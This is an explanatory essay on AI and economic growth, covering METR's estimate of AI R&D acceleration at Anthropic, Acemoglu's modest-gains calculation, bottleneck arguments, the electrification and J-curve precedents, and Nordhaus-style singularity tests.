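METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested whether AI is already speeding up AI research and development. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

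The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many AI tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

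Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human help) less than a year away.

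The extrapolation depends on the ratio λ/β. A large supply of AI labor should speed up research at first whether the ratio is 1/3 or 5. After that, the pace should keep rising if the ratio is above 1. If it is below 1, the pace should slip back unless the company adds computing power fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. METR's one year of data, during which computing power also grew, is too little to tell these cases apart.

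AI research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power, so a researcher who chooses experiments well can make faster progress on the same chips. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, matched the scores of the best attempts by 24 human experts with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The confidence interval for the computing advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

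The best models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so they now reach a given result with much less computing. But their best results have not started improving faster, and their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of what to study, because Sherburn gave every model its research problem. Models seem to be weaker at choosing problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also note that AI has been solving very hard open problems at a fast pace in mathematics, where good open questions already exist and a proof is either right or wrong.

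These findings are mostly about how soon AI could affect the whole economy. If AI keeps improving twice as fast, capabilities that would have taken ten years will take five. Neither METR nor Sherburn measured how much those capabilities would add to output. Research outside AI had not clearly sped up by May 2026, when *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found no rise in US patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times.

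### The objection that research needs physical work

Drug development illustrates a common objection. Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for laboratory work and trials. If AI cut the design time to zero, development would still take eight years, which is only 25 percent faster.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, builds this limit into its model. Even in its extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by then. Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing ordinary work. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the six-year singularity, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions, not because they come from rival camps of economists.

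The scenarios paper calls its research effect a likely lower bound, since its model stops at 2030 and omits important feedback between research and automation. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that explosive growth still occurs if task automation advances fast enough. In the drug example, robots might run the laboratory and better simulations might replace some trials, which would also shorten the eight years. Trammell and Korinek add that automated research would speed up the development of machines that can do physical work.

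This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on the speed of automation, and nobody has shown that physical work will follow quickly. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics. As an argument about the near future, the reply should convince readers who expect capable, cheap robots within a few years, but not those who expect them to take decades.

Governments could also slow growth down. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They point out that England tried for decades to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got them out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it at home. A country that limited AI within its own hospitals and courts would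 have an easier task.

### Which signs should come first

In his Bank of England talk, Korinek listed the symptoms he would expect from a take-off, starting with the earliest:

1. Money, chips, talent and energy flow into the AI sector, and AI capabilities improve rapidly.
2. Science speeds up in fields other than AI, and cognitive work loses value relative to other things.
3. Robots that can build more robots reduce the value of physical labor.
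4. The economy grows rapidly.

On this view, rapid growth comes last, so ordinary GDP growth in 2027 would be only weak evidence against it. The early signs, heavy investment and better AI, are already visible, but they are likely under the rival views too.

Faster science outside AI would be more informative. Shenk suggests watching patents per dollar of research spending, the time from the start of a project to its first patent filing, and success rates in clinical trials. He considers the most important threshold to be the point where research output starts to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. Inside the AI companies, the equivalent test is to repeat METR's measurement. If AI does a growing share of the research and progress still falls back to its pace before October 2025, the feedback is probably too weak to drive explosive growth.

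## The case for modest gains

Supporters of the modest-gains view argue that AI does only part of the economy's work, and that the remaining work limits how much total output can rise, even if AI improves quickly. The best-known estimate, from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

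### Acemoglu's calculation

Suppose that drafting contracts accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent. The economy can draft the same contracts as before and has resources worth 0.2 percent of GDP left over for other things. Adding up such savings across all tasks gives the gain in TFP. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes in a competitive economy:

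TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu built each of these two numbers from two others:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI, as a share of wages | 20 percent | Ratings of about 19,000 job tasks, made with the AI model GPT-4 |
| Part of that work that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23 percent | A study of computer vision |
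| Saving in labor costs | 27 percent | Average of two experiments |
| Labor's share of costs in the affected industries | 53.5 percent | National accounts |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of GDP affected, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent. Multiplying the other two gives the average saving, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. The product of these results is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent. Some comparisons, including Shenk's, use 0.71 percent, which comes from a draft that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* quoted in April 2024.

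The 27 percent saving is the average of a 40 percent gain in speed on short writing tasks and a 14 percent gain among customer service workers. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because few jobs consist of such well-defined tasks. Including it would raise his estimate to 0.89 percent.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent, because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Unlike diagnosing an illness or hiring someone, an easy task such as keeping equipment records has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. He classified about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumed that AI would save only 7 percent of labor costs there, a guess equal to half the customer service figure.

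GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because a more productive economy attracts investment. Acemoglu's main estimates of the GDP gain are 0.9 to 1.2 percent over the decade, and about 1.6 percent at most. He points out that people would not be better off by the same amount, because they would consume less to fund the extra investment.

The 23 percent figure is probably the weakest input. It comes from research on computer vision alone, and Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI because he had no other source.

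### Doubling the inputs, and updating them to 2026

Because the formula is a product, doubling any one input doubles the answer. Korinek and colleagues use the same formula with newer data. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's work, measured by wages, and that people used it for those tasks about 10 percent of the time. They put the gain on each use at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which means costs fall by about 26 to 36 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the lower estimate of the gain gives 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025.

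| Inputs | TFP gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's published values | 0.66 percent over ten years |
| Any one input doubled | 1.3 percent over ten years |
| AI profitable for all exposed work | 2.9 percent over ten years |
| Exposed work, profitable part and labor saving all doubled | 5.3 percent over ten years |
| Mid-2026 values | 0.25 to 0.38 percent so far |
| 2030, modest scenario | 0.7 percent since 2024 |
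| 2030, substantial scenario | 3.2 percent since 2024 |
| 2030, extreme scenario | 14 percent since 2024 |

*The 2030 rows apply the formula to assumptions by Korinek and colleagues, who attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The formula becomes less accurate as the gains grow.*

The upper half of the table is a good argument for the modest-gains view. AI would add less than 0.3 points a year even if the true gain were four times Acemoglu's estimate, and about half a point if three of his inputs were each twice as large as he thought.

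The mid-2026 row fits his own estimate less well. If the row is right, the economy had already obtained between 40 and 60 percent of the ten-year gain he estimated after about two and a half years. But the total gain is still far too small to see in official productivity statistics.

The argument for modest gains could fail because its inputs tend to rise together. Better AI can do more tasks, is worth using more often and saves more each time. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all work by 2030, people use it 60 percent of the time on those tasks, and it cuts costs by 55 percent.

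### Bottlenecks

If AI made some tasks almost free, the gain would depend on how well those tasks could replace others. Suppose a hospital employs ten clerks and ten nurses, who together treat 100 patients a day, and AI takes over all the paperwork at no cost. If the clerks retrain as nurses, the hospital can treat 200 patients a day, and its whole wage bill goes to nursing. Better AI paperwork would not raise that number, because paperwork cannot replace nursing.

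The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) illustrates it with an economy that produces information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information becomes relatively cheap. If the two are poor substitutes, people spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts, and overall growth slows toward that sector's pace. If they are good substitutes, spending moves to information and growth speeds up.

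Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending tended to move toward the categories whose prices rose fastest, as Baumol's argument predicts, though the results varied by period.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task replaces another. At 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as in the hospital. Now suppose that an economy combines many equally important tasks and uses only labor. A share s of the tasks becomes free, and the workers who did them move to the others. If σ is below 1, output rises by the factor:

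(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Part of this gain comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, each of which now has 1/(1 − s) times as much labor. The rest comes from using more of the free tasks in place of scarce ones, which multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). With half of all tasks free and σ at 0.5, each part doubles output, so output rises fourfold. As σ approaches 0, the second part disappears and output only doubles.

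| Share of tasks made free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.04 times |
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |

These are ceilings that hold however good AI becomes at the free tasks, but they are very sensitive to σ. With half of all tasks free, a σ of 0.75 would allow a sixteenfold rise, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

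In their preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3. Most of the studies they cite on how easily machines replace workers give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they explain that σ for individual tasks should be lower. They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as a σ below 1 predicts. Korinek and colleagues, who use 0.5, note that some estimates are above 1.

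Jones and Tonetti also consider a more pessimistic case, in which AI makes some tasks free but the output of all other tasks stays the same. Free software would then raise GDP by about 1 percent. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and AI did all of it for free, the gain would be about 19 percent. If the displaced workers moved freely to other tasks, the formula above would give a gain of about 78 percent. That is too optimistic, since an accountant who becomes an electrician needs tools and training, but it shows how much the gain depends on what displaced workers do next.

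### From a ceiling to a slow rise

Gains could be large even with a ceiling, since a single doubling of output over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. The case for modest gains therefore also needs a reason why little of the change will happen in the next decade.

One reason is that most of the gain comes late in automation. In the table above, automating the first 20 percent of tasks adds much less than automating the last 20 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. History gives some support for this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his evidence that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet did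 not raise that long-run rate. They may have been necessary just to keep it at 2 percent, and AI could do the same.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. Their results support the modest-gains view if machines continue to improve as they have across US business since 1950. In that simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. But if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

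The historical data behind both simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines were doing in each period. Based on those estimates, machines in the business sector have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Another reason to expect slow change is that institutions adapt slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but firms have to reorganize their work to benefit from a new technology, and with electricity that reorganization took decades.

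Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A hospital or an airline needs evidence that a system is reliable in its own conditions, and much of that evidence comes only from careful, limited use. Even a more capable model has to go through this step. For example, a carmaker can't responsibly put a million untested self-driving cars on the road to learn faster.

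In medical imaging, for example, AI is more accurate than most radiologists, according to Shenk. But a hospital that wants to rely on AI must satisfy device regulators and find out how insurers will pay for it, and US law has not settled who is liable if the software misses a tumor. Health care is roughly a tenth of GDP in rich countries, so slow change there holds back growth in the whole economy.

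Shenk also gives the opposing case, that AI could speed up its own adoption by helping firms comply with regulations, and that investors will pay to remove obstacles if the returns are high enough. These arguments are more convincing for paperwork than for liability, which legislators and courts have to settle.

### Replies to the modest-gains view

Critics can fairly say that Acemoglu's evidence is out of date. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers he left out used a tool built on GPT-3. He also expected little progress on hard tasks. He thought, for instance, that writing academic papers about climate research would stay harder for AI than his own classification implied. But Hall and Myers found that the newest models already do well at designing studies.

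This reply casts more doubt on the estimate of which tasks AI can do than on the estimate of how much it saves. The savings that Korinek and colleagues take from newer field trials start at 26 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's 27. An analysis of conversations with the AI model Claude implies a much larger saving, about 80 percent of the cost of a task. With that figure and the mid-2026 values, the formula gives a TFP gain of 1.3 percent, twice what Acemoglu expected over ten years. Korinek and colleagues assume much less for 2026, even in their extreme scenario.

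Another reply is that the calculation covers only existing tasks. It leaves out new products. It also leaves out discoveries, because Acemoglu thought large advances in science were unlikely within ten years. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI is solving major problems in mathematics, though faster mathematics may take a long time to affect GDP. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his other choices and, by Jones and Tonetti's account, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

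Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more, but warns that some would do harm. He cites a study of social media in which users valued a month of access at $53 on average, yet would have paid $19 for everyone in their network, including themselves, to leave the platforms. He calculates that if AI expanded such products by 2 percent of GDP, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. His example is speculative, but it is a good reason not to count every new AI product as abundance.

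Another objection to the bottleneck argument concerns timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because of a belief that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti's own model allows for this, since income in their fast simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against explosive growth while people still do much of the work, but they are little help in predicting how long that will last.

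### What would embarrass this view

Several years of unusually fast TFP growth would be the clearest evidence against the case for modest gains. TFP in the US business sector has grown by an average of 1.2 percent a year since 1950. An average above 2 percent from 2026 through 2030, with no recovery from a recession to explain it, would be very hard to reconcile with a gain of a few tenths of a point.

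The formula gives an earlier warning if the modest-gains view is too low. A gain of 0.3 points a year adds up to about 3 percent over a decade. AI would produce that much if it did 12 percent of the economy's work and cut the cost of that work by about 36 percent, as in the substantial scenario for 2030. The mid-2026 estimate was only 1.4 percent of the work (0.14 × 0.10). If surveys of AI use showed 12 percent by 2030, with savings that large, the economy would have gained in about six years as much as the modest-gains view allows for a decade.

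Fast adoption where the view expects delay would also count against it, especially if hospitals began to let AI make decisions without a doctor's review. So would a lasting rise in the share of income people spend on services that AI has made much cheaper, because σ would then probably be above 1 and the ceiling would disappear. A few years of growth in that share would not be enough to show this, since the share of income spent on computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

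## The case for large gains that arrive late

Slow productivity growth over the next few years would fit both the modest-gains view and the delayed-gains view. Supporters of the delayed-gains view expect AI to bring a boom like those that followed electricity and computers, once firms have reorganized their work around it. Both technologies spread for decades before productivity growth picked up.

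### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while they spread. Once every shop that wants a barcode scanner has one, scanners stop adding to growth. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) look for three features of such a technology: wide adoption, knock-on inventions and continual improvement. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) has all three. For example, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Knock-on inventions include tools that connect AI to robots and agents that edit and test software on their own.

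They are less sure that firms will reorganize. The firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI were mostly highly digital from the start, so they had little to change.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle much by itself. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept was "getting out of hand" because the proposed lists of these technologies were so long.

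### Electric motors in factories

The electric motor is the best-known example of a delayed boom. In a 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

American factories probably began to use electric motors in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine one. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work.

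| Years | Growth in output per hour, US manufacturing | Electrification |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 1.4 percent a year | Steam still supplies about 80 percent of power at the end |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3 percent a year | Electricity gains ground |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1 percent a year | Electricity supplies just over half of power by 1919 |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6 percent a year | Electricity reaches nearly 80 percent, and new factory layouts spread |
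| 1929–1937 | 2.0 percent a year | The Great Depression |

*Growth rates calculated from the productivity index in Devine's article.*

The boom began about 36 years after the first motors. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. During the boom, productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

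Rising wages were another common cause, alongside electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labor. The same technology can evidently produce gains of very different sizes. British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the late 1930s, but total factor productivity (TFP) in British manufacturing grew only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5 percent a year in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

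In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, Paul David used the history of electric motors to explain this, arguing that firms needed more time. US productivity did grow faster from 1995 to 2004, which Baily and colleagues put at about fifty years after the basic inventions in computing. This supports the delayed-gains view, but David and Wright warned against using the comparison to predict another boom. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that the gains must come.

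### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be an error in the statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how such an error would first hide productivity growth and later exaggerate it.

When a firm pays a team to redesign its work around AI, the better way of working is an asset that will help the firm produce more for years. Statisticians usually do not count this asset as output, although they would count an office if the team built one. The firm therefore seems to be paying for work that produces nothing, so its measured productivity falls.

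Later the new way of working starts to pay off. The firm sells more, and statisticians count those sales, but they still do not count the asset that made them possible. The firm seems to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity grows faster than its true productivity. For TFP, the error is roughly:

measured growth − true growth = (hidden assets' share of income × growth in hidden assets) − (hidden spending's share of output × growth in hidden spending)

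In the invented economy below, workers and machines provide 100 units of input every year, and true productivity always grows 2 percent a year. Every $4 spent on reorganization adds one hidden unit of input from the next year on. In year 2, for example, the economy has 100.5 units of input and each produces $1.04, so total output is $104.6. Statisticians miss the $4 spent on reorganization that year and record $100.6.

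| Year | Hidden inputs | Total output | Hidden spending | Measured output | True productivity growth | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100.0 | $0 | $100.0 | | |
| 1 | 0 | $102.0 | $2 | $100.0 | 2.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | $104.6 | $4 | $100.6 | 2.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 | $107.7 | $4 | $103.7 | 2.0 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 4 | 2.5 | $110.9 | $2 | $108.9 | 2.0 percent | 5.0 percent |
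| 5 | 3.0 | $113.7 | $0 | $113.7 | 2.0 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 6 | 3.0 | $116.0 | $0 | $116.0 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |

Measured growth is too low only while hidden spending is rising quickly. Spending is the same in years 2 and 3, yet measured growth is already too high in year 3. High spending on reorganization can therefore explain weak productivity growth only if it keeps rising.

The example should also worry optimists, because the early years of a measured boom may overstate the technology's effect. Measured growth reaches 5 percent in year 4 even though true productivity growth never changes.

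### How long the error has lasted

The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated hidden assets from stock prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings, equipment and other recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. The paper found that counting the hidden assets tied to computers and software would put US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

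The error varied widely by type of investment. Research and development showed almost none, because firms had invested in it at a steady pace for decades. In the 2018 draft, the error for computer hardware had begun to reverse by 2016. For software, it began in the 1990s and was still growing more than 20 years later. Syverson wrote in an August 2026 summary for the Economic Innovation Group that measured productivity can be too low for well over a decade, by more than 10 percent cumulatively.

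That is a large error, but it accumulated slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, and it widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from then until 2017. The estimate also depends on their assumption, based on earlier research, that each dollar of software comes with about $10 of total market value. If investors are too optimistic about technology companies, the method will count hidden assets that do not exist.

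The J-curve also does not explain the slowdown that followed the computer boom. Official TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points a year lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. The 2018 draft's correction for hidden assets increased that gap to 1.68 points.

### Slow growth as evidence for nothing

The main weakness of the delayed-gains view is that slow growth hardly counts against it. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was in wide use, this would not show that AI was having no effect. His logic is right, but it allows someone who expects a boom to keep expecting it for a decade or more, whatever the productivity figures show. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that there may be a J-curve for AI, then added, "Maybe not" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

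The cause of fast growth is also disputed. Brynjolfsson believes that the US has begun to benefit from its earlier investments, while CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the recent figures mostly to routine adjustment in the labor market.

Researchers can test this view by looking for the reorganization itself. If true output grows 3 percent a year but the statistics show 2 percent, hidden spending that started from zero would have to reach about 5 percent of total output after five years. In the US economy of 2024, that would have been about $1.4 trillion a year, or the pay and benefits of roughly 13 million workers. Accounts can miss this work, but surveys that ask managers and employees how they spend their time should find it. If few people are redesigning work or retraining, the J-curve is a poor explanation for slow growth.

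By the same arithmetic, the J-curve can hardly explain why double-digit growth would be missing from the statistics. If true growth were 10 percent a year and measured growth 2 percent, then after only three years a fifth of all output would have to be reorganization that the statistics don't count.

Another test is whether early adopters pull ahead. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in US manufacturing, mostly before generative AI. At first, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use went with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021.

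This is some of the best evidence for the delayed-gains view, though the measured recovery leaves out firms that failed along the way. It also suggests that much of the early dip is real and not an accounting error that better statistics would correct. Plants built up unfinished goods. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked, which explains about half of their productivity losses.

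If this view is right about generative AI, firms that reorganized early should become more productive than similar rivals within a few years, and the gap should keep growing. MIT Sloan reports that the manufacturers that adopted AI also gained market share, but that would be a worse measure because a firm can gain market share only by taking it from other firms.

The view also needs an end date, such as the one in Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who doubts that AI will be a revolution. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029, according to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that the bet was more about reputation (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity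 boom*, 2025). Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 66 percent chance of winning.

The bet is a poor test of a large boom because its threshold is low. Gordon put productivity growth in the 2010s at 1.1 percent a year, but Syverson now puts it at about 1.5 percent. Brynjolfsson would then need only 0.3 points more to win, which could also happen if AI's gains are modest. The bet also covers almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and he could win even if AI didn't cause the growth.

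A better forecast would name a higher rate and a later period, such as average growth of at least 2.5 percent a year from 2030 through 2035. Supporters who think AI will spread faster than electricity should be willing to accept a date like this. If AI took as long as the electric motor did, the boom would begin around 2058, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. A forecast that distant would help few of the people who have to make decisions about AI now.

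### How large a boom to expect

According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Some AI boosters predict an increase of 5 to 10 points, which has never happened across a whole economy. The table assumes output would otherwise grow 2 percent a year.

| Added to annual growth | Total annual growth | Extra output after ten years |
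|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points, near the top of the modest-gains view | 2.3 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 to 1.5 points, like past booms | 3 to 3.5 percent | 10 to 16 percent |
| 8 points, double-digit growth | 10 percent | 113 percent |

Even in the 1920s, productivity grew more slowly outside the factories. David and Wright cite estimates that TFP rose 76 percent over the decade in manufacturing but 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or about 2 percent a year.

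AI might add less to growth than past booms did. Baily and colleagues point out that the current growth rate already includes the contribution of earlier digital technologies. If that contribution is fading, generative AI will have to make up for the loss before it can raise growth.

A boom of the usual size would make people much better off and prove the modest-gains view wrong, but it would not be evidence that double-digit growth is coming. Musk's guess that US growth will exceed 3.3 percent in 2027 could come true in an ordinary boom, and several more years at that pace would still resemble the late 1990s.

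## What each view predicts, and when the predictions separate

All three views are consistent with several more years of ordinary growth, so forecasters have looked for other statistics that might distinguish the views. Nordhaus, whose data on prices and spending support the bottleneck argument, began circulating drafts of tests for an economic singularity in 2015 and published the tests in 2021.

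### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his model, the economy produces everything with labor and information capital, such as computers and software, and this capital becomes more productive every year. The outcome depends on σ, which here measures how easily capital replaces labor:

capital's share of income ÷ labor's share of income ∝ (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

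Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between effective capital and labor. If σ is above 1, better machines raise capital's share of income and growth accelerates without limit. If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks toward zero and labor limits growth.

| Test | Reason | Result on US data to about 2014 |
|---|---|---|
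| σ is above 1 | Below 1, better machines matter less and less | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | A singularity means faster growth | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines take over production | Weakly positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Improving machines accumulate quickly | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
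| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It should approach 100 percent | Weakly positive: rising, but slowly |
| Statistics are missing a productivity boom | Unrecorded improvements in computers would raise measured productivity in the industries that use them | Negative: no broad rise in those industries |

Even the two positive results suggest a singularity is far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach the same share of all capital. Nordhaus warns that housing or measurement errors may explain part of the rise in capital's share of income.

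Many people who expect a fast transformation object that these data could not have shown it coming. If growth takes off only after AI crosses a threshold, such as doing AI research without human help, statistics from before the threshold will look normal. In the formula above, the σ of 1.25 from Nordhaus's simulation makes the exponent 0.2. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, effective capital per worker must grow about 7,800-fold. That takes 64 years at 15 percent a year, but only 13 years if effective capital doubles every year. Nordhaus's critics reject his assumption that the old pace will continue.

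The objection is sound, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite economic statistics from before the threshold as signs of a takeoff, and has to rely on measurements of AI itself. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a middle position. They counted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but noted that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions.

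### Stanford's monthly update

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now runs a monthly version of this exercise, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It leaves out σ and unrecorded productivity because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of either.

The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. It would rise if machines accumulated before they raised output much, as Nordhaus expected. In a full takeoff, however, each machine would produce more and more, so the ratio would fall.

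New indicators include energy use, real interest rates, and capital's share of a product's cost along its whole supply chain. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they would see less reason to save. Capital's share would reach 100 percent for machines that could build copies of themselves with no human work.

For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. They then simulate where the series could be today if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against it, and the rest are neutral.

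| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; labor productivity; TFP; capital's share along supply chains (two measures); total energy use |
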